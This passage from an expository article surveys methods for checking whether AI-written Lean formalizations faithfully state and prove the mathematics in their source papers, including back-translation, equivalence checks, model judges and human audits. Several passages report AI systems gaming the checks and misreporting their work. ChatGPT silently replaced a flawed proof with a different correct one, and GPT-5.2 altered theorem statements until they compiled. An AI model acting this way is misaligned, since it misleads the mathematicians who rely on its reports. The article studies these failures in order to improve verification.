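inverted:  ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

In the faithful version, a single point *x* must do at least as well as every *y*. In the inverted version, *x* may depend on *y*, so one can always take *x* = *y*, and the statement is true of every function, continuous or not.

Suppose a model translates the inverted version as "for every point *y* of *K* there is a point *x* of *K*, possibly depending on *y*, with *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*)". A mathematician who knows no Lean will see at once that this is not the extreme value theorem, which requires the same *x* to work for every *y*.

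Another model might write, "A continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains a value at least as large as any of its values." This is smoother but hides the error, because the English is ambiguous about whether one value has to serve for all the others. A model might even match the hypotheses to the famous theorem and write that *f* attains its maximum. Hiding the textbook doesn't prevent this, because the model learned the theorem in training.

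A back-translation could easily hide a mistranslation reported in *Beyond Compilation*. A textbook theorem says that an analytic function *g* on a region has a logarithm exactly when *g* is never zero and maps every loop in the region to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing 0. For each loop γ, the Lean version requires only that some loop through the right point can shrink this way, not that this loop is the image of γ. A loop that stays at that point always qualifies, so the condition always holds. The Lean statement therefore claims that every analytic function without zeros has a logarithm, which is false for *g*(*z*) = *z* on the plane without 0. Two model judges that read the Lean directly noticed the problem and gave the translation 4 out of 10. But if a back-translator had written that every loop "has a corresponding loop" of the right kind, the word "corresponding" would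 have implied the missing condition.

Even a literal translation can mislead. Another example in the same paper states that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version reads the same way, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every hypothesis and the Lean statement is false. One model judge gave this translation 10 out of 10 and the other gave it 6. Three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

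### Read-back on Prove2Me

A useful back-translation has to be pedantic. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where people set up formalization projects and AI agents supply the proofs. Before a project opens, an agent receives each key Lean statement and the definitions behind it, but not the original source. It writes the statement out in ordinary mathematics, making every hypothesis explicit and unfolding any unusual definitions. A person then compares this "read-back" with the source.

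For example, a project on Erdős Problem 390 includes a Lean theorem that two conditions are equivalent when *n* < *M*. The first is that some distinct whole numbers from *n* + 1 to *M* have the product *n*!. The second is that some distinct numbers from the same range have the product *M*!/(*n*!)². A comment in the file calls this the "complement formulation", because the numbers left out of the first set have the second product. The read-back shows that the theorem doesn't require the two sets to be complementary and that it allows *n* to be 0. Leaving out the complement requirement is harmless here, since taking the complement of either set gives the other, but the read-back lets the person comparing the statements check this rather than assume it.

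The person who proposes a project must confirm each statement in its core separately, and a moderator reviews the project before release. The core consists of the main goal, its definitions, and the milestone lemmas that outline the proof. As with Comparator, agents may add any number of other lemmas that no person checks. Chen and colleagues report the size, cost and duration of several completed projects, but these figures don't measure how often a read-back hides an error.

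### Translation by fixed rules

A grammar can't recognise a famous theorem, so it can't silently correct one. Ranta (2026), in *Symbolic Informalization*, outlines Informath, a project that translates formal mathematics into several natural languages by fixed rules. It converts Lean, Rocq or Agda into Dedukti, the logical framework that also serves as a hub between proof assistants. A second system, Grammatical Framework, then produces grammatical sentences. Two simple rules of this kind might be

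```
∀ y ∈ K, P   →   "for every element y of K, P"
∃ x ∈ K, P   →   "there exists an element x of K such that P"
```

These rules turn the inverted extreme value theorem into "for every element *y* of *K*, there exists an element *x* of *K* such that *f*(*y*) is less than or equal to *f*(*x*)". The quantifiers stay in order because no rule can swap them. The same input always gives the same output, so somebody who finds a faulty rule can correct it for all later translations.

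The rules need a dictionary, though, and a dictionary can repeat a misleading name. In the false proof of the twin prime conjecture discussed earlier, `IsTwin p` required only that *p* be prime. If the dictionary translates `IsTwin` as "is a twin prime", the translation will read well but be wrong. A language model can look up the definition and point out the missing condition. It can also explain a convention such as Mathlib's inverse of a singular matrix. An auditor who has both translations can use the rule-based one to check the order and scope of the quantifiers and the model's to find out what the names mean.

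### Proving that a statement matches a reference

Lean can sometimes prove that two formal statements match, so benchmarks often include an expert-written reference statement. Deciding what should count as a match is difficult. *ProofBridge* (2025) uses definitional equality, supplemented by a limited proof search. Definitional equality alone is too strict because two statements that list the same hypotheses in a different order fail the test.

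But accepting any proof of equivalence is too lenient because, as noted earlier, any two true statements imply each other. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) uses a pair of true statements to show how a mistranslation can compile: there are infinitely many odd numbers, and there are infinitely many primes. To derive the first from the second, one can argue that every prime except 2 is odd. Nothing about odd numbers helps in the other direction, yet Lean accepts

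```
theorem primes_from_odds (h : InfinitelyManyOdds) :
    InfinitelyManyPrimes := euclid
```

where `euclid` is an ordinary proof that there are infinitely many primes. The proof ignores the assumption `h`, and Lean has no rule against that.

The equivalence is uninformative because both statements are closed, meaning they don't depend on an unspecified *n*. Each is either true or false, and the equivalence compares only those truth values. "*n* is odd" and "*n* is prime" do depend on *n*, and a claim that they agree for every *n* fails at 9, which is odd but not prime. So an equivalence between two definitions can be informative even though an equivalence between two proved theorems is not.

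BEq, short for Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence, tries to close this loophole by limiting the proof. Wu and colleagues used a version of it for the translation test described earlier, in which a program takes these steps:

1. It creates a Lean file that contains one of the two statements as an assumed theorem.
2. It adds the other statement as the goal and searches for a proof with a restricted set of tactics. The first of these, `exact?`, looks for a single existing theorem that finishes the goal.
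3. It swaps the two statements and repeats the search. The pair passes only if both searches succeed.

The original method also uses a language model to suggest tactics. Wu and colleagues replaced the model with a fixed sequence of tactics so that repeated runs give the same result. BEq+, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024), uses a fixed sequence too.

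A restricted search can still prove an easy theorem without using the assumed one. *SemantEq* (2026) gives a pair of statements that people had labelled as not equivalent, in which each has its own direct proof. Searching the proof for the assumed theorem's name is not enough to rule this out, because a proof can mention a theorem without depending on it. The paper's method therefore examines the proof term.

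*AIProver* (2026) describes a related failure. Suppose the reference statement is that *n* + 0 = *n* for every *n*, and the candidate is only that 3 + 0 = 3. The general statement implies the special case, and automation can prove the general statement without using the special case, so BEq+ accepts the pair. AIProver first checks whether either statement is provable on its own. If so, it rejects the match unless `exact?` proved each statement using the other. The check also detects statements that simple tactics can prove, which are suspicious if the original theorem was hard.

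We learn much less when BEq fails to prove two translations equivalent, because they may still be equivalent. *Beyond Compilation* used BEq to compare 40 expert-confirmed translations with 183 other translations of the same statements, all accepted by its model judges. BEq certified 113 pairs as equivalent and left 70 undecided. It certified all 46 pairs that used the same encoding, but only 67 of the 137 that encoded the mathematics differently.

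Definitions cause a problem that is harder to fix. If a reference defines its own type of graph and the candidate defines an identical type, Lean still treats the two as different, and BEq+ doesn't match them. In *FYAN*, Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026) found that 91 of the 143 reference statements in FormalTCS, a computer science benchmark, declare their own types. BEq+ certified only five translations by the general-purpose system they tested, all for the 52 statements that don't declare their own types.

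An auditor of a new theorem usually has no reference statement, and writing one amounts to writing a challenge file, with the same risk of mistakes.

### True statements that miss the question

Some researchers use Lean to judge mathematical answers written in ordinary language. One model answers a problem, another translates the problem and answer into Lean, and an automatic prover tries to prove the resulting statement. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, examined what such proofs establish. They used 378 short-answer problems with 32 attempted solutions each, and had a small model translate up to four different answers per problem.

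The process produced 314 proved statements. An automated check classified 22.9% of them as trivial, such as *X* = *X*, and 73.6% as correct and non-trivial. But many of the non-trivial ones had little to do with the problem. For a problem whose answer is 129, one statement was

```
∃ n, n > 125 ∧ n = 129
```

This is true, and a proof takes one line, but the condition that made 129 the answer is missing.

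One annotator checked by hand 45 examples selected from different categories. All six arithmetic identities were faithful, and none of the six statements about divisors, existence and the like were. Weighting the results by category size gives an estimate that about 43% of the 314 statements were faithful.

That estimate is rough. Six successes out of six are compatible with a true rate of only 54%, and the arithmetic identities make up 40% of the proved statements. The translator was also a weak model by current standards. Using a specialised model instead raised the share of problems with a proved answer from 28% to 79%, but Bourigault and colleagues did not repeat the faithfulness audit for the new translations. The gap between 73.6% and 43% nevertheless shows that a triviality test can't detect a statement that is true and substantial but irrelevant to the original problem.

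### What model judges look for

A model judge compares the Lean code with the original prose, so it doesn't need a reference. Its instructions usually divide the comparison into parts. *FaithSieve* (2026) has the model score several aspects separately, including whether the code preserves the objects, the direction of implications, the order of quantifiers and the negations. A high total can't compensate for a low score on a critical aspect.

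Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, reduce the comparison to two questions, whether the Lean statement implies the textbook statement and whether the textbook statement implies the Lean one. If both answers are yes, the translation is faithful. If only the first is yes, the Lean statement is stronger, which is acceptable. If the first answer is no, the Lean statement does not establish what the textbook claims. The instructions warn the judge that an extra hypothesis makes a theorem weaker, because the theorem then applies to fewer cases, and that it is a common mistake to think the hypothesis makes it stronger.

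They used the two questions in two ways. In the direct comparison, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro received both the textbook statement and its Lean version. In the other, it received only the Lean version and translated it into prose, which OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compared with the textbook statement. The table shows how often each method found a mismatch in three AI-written formalizations.

| Formalization | Mismatches, direct | Mismatches, by back-translation | Agreement between methods |
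|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath, numerical analysis | 42% | 40% | 72.6% |
| M2F, mainly real and convex analysis | 25% | 26% | 74.7% |
| RepoProver, combinatorics | 18% | 19% | 78.4% |

The two methods flagged similar numbers of mismatches, but not always in the same statements. For OpenMath, Meek and colleagues' own formalization, the direct method flagged 40 of 95 statements and the other flagged 38. The methods agreed on 72.6% of the statements, which means that both flagged only about 26 of the same ones, and each flagged a dozen or so that the other accepted.

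Two of the paper's authors graded 20 OpenMath statements, without outside reviewers. They agreed with all ten of the direct judge's acceptances and eight of its ten rejections. In one confirmed mismatch, the Lean file replaced a textbook theorem about matrices of any size *n* with seven separate theorems for *n* = 1 to 7. In one of the two rejections they disagreed with, the textbook calls a matrix stable if some constant bounds all its powers. The Lean definition takes the constant as an input, so that its existence can be stated later. This is normal practice in Mathlib, but the judge treated the input as an extra hypothesis. The reported 42% is therefore probably a little too high.

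The M2F figures are a weaker measure of faithfulness to a textbook, because for 1,834 of the 1,864 entries the "original" prose was M2F's own description of the theorem. For those entries, a mismatch means that M2F's code and comments are inconsistent, but the two may also match because both depart from the textbook in the same way.

### The human reviews in *Beyond Compilation*

*Beyond Compilation* has the most thorough human check on model judges. Its rule accepts a Lean translation if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro give it at least 9 out of 10. Three reviews tested the rule:

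| Translations reviewed | Reviewers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 that both judges accepted, from a random sample | one expert | 67 faithful |
| All 67 that compiled but failed the rule | three people, without seeing the judges' verdicts | majority found 54 unfaithful |
| 59 by another system, Aristotle, on randomly chosen statements | the same three people | majority agreed with the rule on 54 |

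The first two rows concern a single GPT-5.2 agent. In both the GPT-5.2 sample and the Aristotle sample, people confirmed about 96% of the rule's acceptances but only 77% to 81% of its rejections, so its errors are mostly rejections of good translations.

The human majority also missed errors. Newer models reviewed some of the translations again and flagged two that most of the people had missed, and Lean confirmed both. In one, the translator had dropped the hypothesis *a* ≤ *b*, without which the statement is false.

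The paper also helps explain how statements that compile can be unfaithful. A model can get rid of an error message by changing the theorem. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. When it could see Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. Feedback therefore also raised the number of translations that compiled but that the judges did not accept, from 9 to 76.

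A fixed judge becomes less useful as translators improve. As the judge, GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 rejections and classified only 4 as translation errors. Opus was reviewing some of its own work, and nobody reviewed the accepted translations, so the translators' error rates remain unknown. Independently of the reviewers, Lean proved in nine cases that two translations were equivalent even though GPT-5.2 had graded them differently.

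As bad translations become rarer, a larger share of a judge's rejections are false alarms, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are bad, it rejects 270 of those and 70 good ones, so most rejections are justified. If only 10 are bad, it rejects 9 of those and 99 good ones, so about 92% of its rejections are false alarms. A person who investigates every rejection may soon stop taking them seriously.

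### Human approval in M2F and slots in Fyan

In *M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a domain expert compares each theorem with the linked passage in the source, checking its quantifiers, hypotheses, conclusion and domain. A theorem that fails does not enter the evaluation. Wang, Ma and colleagues use models only to decide what people should look at first. They do not count a model's approval as evidence of correctness, because a model also wrote the statements and model reviewers may miss the same subtle changes.

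All 875 candidate statements passed this audit, which is surprising given the error rates in other projects. Meek and colleagues found a 25% mismatch rate, but that doesn't refute the audit's result, because they checked a larger set of declarations and compared most of them with M2F's own descriptions. An independent second reading of even 50 of the 875 would be informative.

Fyan, by Zhao and colleagues, instead limits what the model may decide. Before it sees any Lean, the model breaks the original statement into its logical parts and supports them with quotations. An ordinary program then divides the original and Lean statements into the same kinds of slots, for objects, hypotheses, conclusions and definitions. The model pairs up the slots and describes how each pair relates. The program computes the grades, and the lowest one decides the result. If the original assumes *x* > 0 and *x*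 < 1 but the Lean statement assumes only *x* > 0, the slot for *x* < 1 has no partner, which reveals an omission that a fluent summary could hide.

Fyan also takes into account where a change occurs. A change that weakens a hypothesis or strengthens a conclusion is recoverable, because the original theorem still follows. By default, Fyan sends even these statements back for repair. Users can lower the threshold so that it accepts them if the prover shows in Lean that the new statement implies a closer rendering of the source, which someone still has to judge.

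One error that a direct judge missed came from a missing pair of brackets:

```
∑ k in range 5, a + k * d = 70
```

The intended sum adds *a* + *kd* for *k* = 0 to 4, which gives 5*a* + 10*d*. Lean parses the sum as covering only *a*, so the equation becomes 5*a* + *kd* = 70, with an unrelated *k* left over. Fyan works from the expression Lean built, which makes the difference visible.

Zhao and colleagues tested Fyan on 300 statements, half of which experts had labelled as inconsistent with their source. Fyan caught 131 of the 150 inconsistent statements and raised 39 false alarms. A direct judge using the same model caught 123 and raised 8 false alarms. Seven of Fyan's catches were runs that failed to produce a valid record, which counted as rejections. If they are counted as acceptances, Fyan's total falls to 124, one more than the direct judge's.

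Fyan's lead over the direct judge is larger under a stricter set of labels, for which Zhao and colleagues required the Lean to restate the text with only immediately obvious changes. Under these labels, 206 statements are inconsistent. Fyan catches 160 of them, and the direct judge catches 131. But Fyan's design follows the same criterion, so the original labels are a fairer test.

The relabelling also shows how much a measured rate of faithfulness depends on how faithfulness is defined. One exercise asks for a proof that every normal operator has a square root, and the Lean version adds the assumption that the space is finite-dimensional. The textbook assumes this throughout, so the experts accepted the translation. Fyan rejected it because the exercise itself doesn't mention the assumption.

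### When translator and judge make the same mistake

The main objection to all these methods is that the translator, the back-translator and the judge may make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement proves little. In *Beyond Compilation*, Gemini also accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Most were probably faithful, but *Beyond Compilation* warns against treating the second opinion as independent. Wang and colleagues found a benchmark problem with an inconsistent formal statement, which GPT-5.2 Pro and the other leading models they tried had missed. The error came to light when an expert investigated M2F's failure to prove the statement.

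One remedy is to use a judge from a different model family, as Philipp suggested for his agents. This helps less with mistakes that come from the mathematical texts all models train on, such as reading "inverse" as a true inverse.

Blind translation takes little effort and prevents the back-translator from copying the source. But theorem names and comments in Lean files can still reveal information about the source, as the "complement formulation" on Prove2Me illustrates. An auditor can remove the comments and replace suggestive names with neutral ones before asking for a translation, which also forces the model to consult the definitions. Even then, the model may recognise a theorem as famous as the extreme value theorem.

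Human sampling is the strongest of the three replies, because it lets people estimate how often the models are wrong. But if a reviewer checks 60 randomly chosen statements and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 5%, or almost 500 statements in a library of 10,000. That rate may be acceptable for minor lemmas, but sampling offers little assurance about the one theorem people care about, so a person should always read that theorem and the definitions it depends on.

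Auditors can also test their own combination of models before relying on it. They take statements known to be faithful, swap a quantifier in some and drop a hypothesis in others, and count how many of the changes appear in both the back-translation and the judge's report. If the models miss most of the swapped quantifiers, their approval of a new statement is little evidence that its quantifiers are right.

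## Checking a formal proof against the paper published with it

AI-generated formal proofs are often published with a paper that presents the argument in mathematical prose. Lean checks only the formal proof, though readers naturally treat a valid proof as confirmation of the paper too. Even if the formal proof is valid and its final statement is the intended one, the paper's argument may be wrong or differ from the formal one, and the paper may claim more than the Lean files prove.

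### A wrong proof that Lean seems to confirm

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen demonstrate this with the school exercise of showing that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a "proof" that factors the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and treats both factors as nonnegative. Both steps are wrong, since at *x* = 0 the polynomial is 1 but the product is −1, and *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is below 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it switched to the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof.

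In a second example, the original proof was correct. It showed that the trace of *A*² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is non-negative when *A* is a symmetric matrix, by changing to coordinates in which *A* is diagonal. The model's Lean proof skipped the change of coordinates and wrote the trace as a sum of squares. If the change of coordinates had contained a mistake, checking the Lean proof would not have exposed it.

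This happens because the model keeps revising its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel doesn't compare the reasoning with the paper's. If a step in the paper is wrong, a faithful translation can never pass, so the model can succeed only by departing from the paper.

Formalization can still expose errors in a paper if somebody records where the written argument failed. GPT-5.6 Sol formalized almost all of *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) over eight days. On the second day, this revealed gaps in two of the arguments, which several AI reviews had missed. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that reports such failures to a paper's authors. For a paper on neural causal models, the system proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired.

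### Matching a paper to its Lean files

To measure how much of a paper the Lean files cover, an auditor has to find the Lean counterpart of each numbered definition, lemma and theorem. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva et al., 2026) describes LeanTrail, a program that does this. For each item, it picks 20 candidates from the repository by comparing words and names, and a language model decides whether any of them states the same result. Separately, an ordinary program follows the candidate's dependencies and looks for gaps. The model doesn't receive the result of that search. It may misjudge what a theorem says, but it cannot make an unproved theorem count as proved, because the separate program checks that.

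A single progress figure would mislead, as three items from one project show. The paper's first theorem needs one constant *c* that works for every set *A* and every number *N*, but the Lean version lets *c* depend on them. Lemma 7 has a faithful Lean statement, but its proof relies on an unproved result elsewhere. Proposition 19 appears in the project's written plan but has no Lean version.

LeanTrail classified about 92% of 98 items correctly with either GPT-6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Half of the items had no counterpart in the Lean files or the plan, and the program nearly always recognised those, so its error rate on the others was roughly 15%. GPT-6 Sol never wrongly reported an item as fully formalized, but it recognised only about half of the items that were. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised more of them, but about 18% of its reports of full formalization were wrong. GPT-6 Sol's errors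 are safer for an audit, since missing a fully formalized item does less harm than wrongly reporting one. Only seven items were fully formalized, so the rates for that category are rough.

To expose extra hypotheses, *PaperFormalizer* lists each hypothesis of a Lean theorem beside the corresponding assumption in the accompanying paper and marks the hypotheses that the accompanying paper leaves implicit.

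Even if every statement matches, the arguments may differ. The instructions in *AIProver* therefore require each intermediate lemma of the written proof to appear in Lean, and the main proof to use it where the paper does. If the paper argues by induction, the Lean proof must too. Automation can be used to finish steps that the paper also treats as routine, but a library theorem must not replace an argument that the paper spells out.

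The author can save an auditor much of this work. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) comes with a guide that names the Lean declarations for every numbered item and every proof step. The guide also lists where the Lean version differs in form from the paper, such as by giving explicit constants that the paper leaves unspecified. The paper identifies which cited results the Lean files assume as hypotheses instead of proving.

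### OpenAI's ten proofs

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems in a 249-page document, with a Lean proof of each. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that the repository names the Lean declaration, file and axioms for each of twelve main results. The repository lists its review status as "agent-reviewed".

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reports that the model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscript with its help, and the model then formalized the results. The manuscript and the Lean files could therefore diverge during formalization.

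Sienicki and Sienicki's audit draws together 18 assessments of individual chapters, but does not reconstruct the ten proofs. No confirmed error in a main result remains in the assessments. However, they do not necessarily come from 18 independent reviewers, and some chapters, including the one on Connes's conjecture, have only one assessment. The two authors acknowledge that they organised the project and wrote part of the material they evaluate. They also used AI in preparing the article.

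The assessments also differ in depth. One reviewer of the first chapter recalculated a central constant but did not rederive all the estimates around it. For the eighth chapter, which proves Ehrhart's conjecture about the volume of certain convex bodies, one reviewer asked for minor revisions, while another wanted major ones because several steps were too compressed to check. The Lean proof gives good reason to believe the theorem, but it doesn't show that those steps are correct.

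One of the auditors' objections was mistaken. A lemma in the sixth chapter concerns the probability of failure, which the paper marks with a bar over a symbol. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the formula appeared to concern the probability of success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, but the auditors withdrew it after looking at the typeset page.

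Later work supports some of the results by other means. The seventh chapter shows that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can approximate a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points) to within a factor of *n*^(1/400). Sienicki and Sienicki cite a later preprint that raises the factor to nearly *n*^(1/8). If the definitions match, this stronger theorem implies OpenAI's.

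### A quarter of one per cent

The repository keeps the main theorem statements in separate files. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that the proofs take up about 20.6 megabytes and the statements about 55.6 kilobytes, or 0.263% of the released Lean code. On these figures, an auditor who wants to know what OpenAI proved can skip more than 99% of the code.

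But the small part is dense. The twelve statement files contain 38 theorem statements and 218 definitions of their own. The file on the lattice problem has 40 definitions, including its own version of Turing machines and of NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The file on Connes's conjecture has 22 definitions in 223 lines. A reader has to compare each of these definitions with its standard meaning, whereas many people have already examined the definitions in Mathlib.

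Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist. Their count doesn't show how many of the 218 definitions had a counterpart in Mathlib, and it gives a trivial abbreviation the same weight as a difficult construction.

Reading the 0.263% is also only enough to learn which theorems OpenAI proved. Comparing the 249 pages of argument with the Lean proofs requires reading code in the other 20.6 megabytes.

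### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

A group is a set with an operation that behaves like addition or multiplication, and each group has an associated algebra. Different groups can have the same algebra. For example, take the numbers 0 to 3 in binary and add them in two ways. If we carry and drop any third digit, 1 + 1 is 2, and it takes four 1s to get back to 0. If we never carry, every number added to itself gives 0, including 1 + 1. These two groups are different, but they have the same algebra, which amounts to the functions on four points.

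Alain Connes conjectured that a group with two properties cannot have the same algebra as a different group. The first property, called ICC, requires the group to be infinite and every element x except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates gxg⁻¹. The second, property (T), is a strong form of rigidity. According to *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026), OpenAI's counterexample combines a fixed group with either of two others that differ much as the two kinds of addition do. Variations on this construction give an infinite family of groups with the same algebra.

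A day after the announcement, J. L. Nielsen posted a paper claiming that the counterexample fails. According to *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！*, a report by 梦晨 (2026) for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, Nielsen traced the 37,000 lines of Lean and argued that one of the groups has neither property. He objected that the lemmas behind the ICC claim concern transformed objects, not the original group. He also wrote his two objections in Lean, but he did not verify the other group. In mid-September, theHigherGeometer (2026) was still circulating Nielsen's abstract, which concludes that the conjecture remains open.

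Kallel and El Louadi confirm that the formal statement includes the ICC condition explicitly and defines it in the standard way, but they treat it as an open question whether the lemmas apply to the groups used. Lean's kernel checks this, because it rejects any step that applies a lemma to an object that doesn't meet the lemma's conditions. So unless the kernel failed, the groups in OpenAI's Lean theorem satisfy the ICC condition. The repository specifies Lean 4.32.0, which predates the fix for July's soundness bug, so an auditor should repeat the check with a version that includes the fix.

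Nielsen's Lean files don't contradict this. If Lean is consistent, it cannot prove both that a group satisfies the condition and that the same group fails it, so his group must differ from OpenAI's. His case would have been much stronger if he had imported OpenAI's definitions and proved that the groups they define fail the condition. The groups described in the paper might still differ from those in OpenAI's Lean files. That would be an error in the paper, but the conjecture would still be false, because any groups with the required properties refute it.

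An expert still needs to read the other definitions in the statement. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the definition of property (T) considers only spaces in the same universe, or level of types, as the group. This restriction looks harmless for countable groups. If such a group lacks the property, a space with a countable dense subset is enough to show it, and Lean's lowest universe contains copies of all such spaces.

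Kallel and El Louadi report that a mathematician at OpenAI rebutted Nielsen, that commentators found an apparent error in Nielsen's group theory, and that his stated institution appeared to exist only as a website. They take no side and describe the dispute as unresolved in late August. Zhou, working independently of OpenAI at about the same time, built a different pair of groups that also refutes the conjecture, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. He checked selected parts in Lean and thanks several mathematicians for their comments. The case against the conjecture therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's proof alone, but Zhou's pair doesn't confirm the infinite family. MathWorld, an online reference work, already lists that family as established, but this shows only that the result has been accepted there, not that it has been checked again.

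### Where the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code part

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that their solutions can break down, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite at some point. Scientific American wrote that the Lean certification "all but guarantees its correctness." That is reasonable for the theorem if the formal statement is right, but the guarantee doesn't extend to the paper.

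Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared two passages of OpenAI's paper with the closest Lean theorems in a fixed version of its repository, and neither passage matched. They published the comparison on 6 October.

The first is Lemma 8.6, about an equation on a torus, which here is a square with opposite edges joined. Given a function *F*, the lemma finds a function whose rate of change in a fixed direction is *F*, and it bounds that solution:

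```
paper:  first m derivatives of the solution  ≤  C × first m + 4 derivatives of F
Lean:   first m derivatives of the solution  ≤  K × first m + 5 derivatives of F
```

The paper's version is stronger because it assumes less about *F*. Splitting *F* into waves of frequency *k* shows the reason for the difference. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives adds a factor of |*k*|^*m*. A bound on *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* limits each wave to about |*k*|^−(*m*+4). Multiplying the three gives |*k*|^−3. In two dimensions, the number of frequencies of size about *n* grows in proportion to *n*, so the total behaves like the sum of *n* × *n*^−3 = 1/*n*², which is finite. With *m* + 3 derivatives, the same method would give the sum of 1/*n*, which is infinite.

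Four extra derivatives are therefore enough, and Lemma 8.6 is probably correct as printed. The Lean proof uses a fifth and sums |*k*|^−4 instead, so it does not confirm the lemma in the paper. Since *F* has derivatives of every order, requiring the extra derivative need not harm the rest of the proof.

The second passage belongs to a proof that two solutions of the equations are identical. It bounds a quantity involving pressure within a distance of about *R*. In the bounds below, *B* measures the difference between the two velocities there, and *A* measures how sharply that difference varies:

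```
paper:  (C/R) × [ (B + 1)·√B  +  R^(−3/4)·B^(3/4) ]
Lean:   C × [ (√B + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²)  +  R^(−7/4)·B^(3/4) ]
```

The last terms agree once the paper's 1/*R* is multiplied in, but the first terms differ because *A* appears only in the Lean version. The paper cites a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof uses an easier fact about the same operation, but this requires an extra derivative, which is where *A* comes from. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment while the paper's holds at almost every moment, but neither bound follows directly from the other.

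The repository also contains a similar pressure bound that Lean checks but the main theorem apparently never uses. An auditor who matched lemmas only by subject might mistake it for part of the proof.

Bastounis and colleagues compared only two passages, which they did not choose at random, so the comparison does not show how much of the paper differs from the formal proof. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. They also asked GPT-6 Astra about each passage, and it described the mismatches in about three minutes each. But they had told it what they suspected, so its agreement is weak evidence. They describe the manual checking as very time-consuming.

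Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but one that differs from the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The two views are compatible, and the second passage fits OpenAI's explanation well. OpenAI describes its repository as formalizing the "results" in the paper, which is fair if that means the main theorems but would mislead readers who take it to include the lemmas. If there are two proofs, Lean has checked only the one in the code, and people still have to check the one in the paper.

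The 166-page paper is hard to check against its formal proof. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any understanding from the paper. When a reader gets stuck on a step, it may be wrong or just badly explained, and the reader can't tell which from a Lean proof that takes a different route.

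The gap may widen as publishing habits change. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they write it up in an explainable way. A formal proof may even appear without a paper to compare it with.

### Has expert judgement become the scarce resource?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that easy proof checking moves the burden of verification to people. If a field has *H* hours of expert time and one audit takes *a* hours, it can complete *H*/*a* audits. AI systems make it easier to generate results but change neither number, so the backlog grows. They add that someone who reads a proof line by line also notices whether its statement makes sense, and that machine checking removes this extra check.

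They also argue that no program can take over the judgement. A program can compare a formal statement with an informal question only if the question is also put in formal form, and then somebody must decide whether that form is right. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* makes a related argument with a theorem. Suppose a textbook defines a number as the smallest *n* for which some polynomial equation has no solution in whole numbers. If no such *n* exists, a faithful translator should object, but Lean would use 0 without warning. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can decide in every case whether such a number exists.

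Both arguments are sound but prove less than they may seem to. The first shows that the comparison must end in a human judgement, which may be short. The second concerns the worst case. Human translators face the same limit and deal with it by writing "provided that such an *n* exists", and an AI system could do the same.

The evidence from practice is mixed. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* recounts that in spring 2026 Meta announced Lean translations of 26 textbooks, which had been checked for faithfulness mainly by other AI systems. Lean users soon found serious faults. One reported that he could not find a single accurate formalization in a book where Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements. Expert judgement was clearly necessary here, but experts also provided it quickly.

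Kallel and El Louadi mainly compare the August results with an earlier OpenAI result, a May 2026 counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points. Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, published a human-verified version in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, and the result soon gained acceptance. But noze reports that OpenAI had privately sent them the proof beforehand. The August results had no comparable review before their release, so the contrast may be due to a company not consulting experts rather than to a shortage of experts. Other mathematicians also built on one of the August results within weeks.

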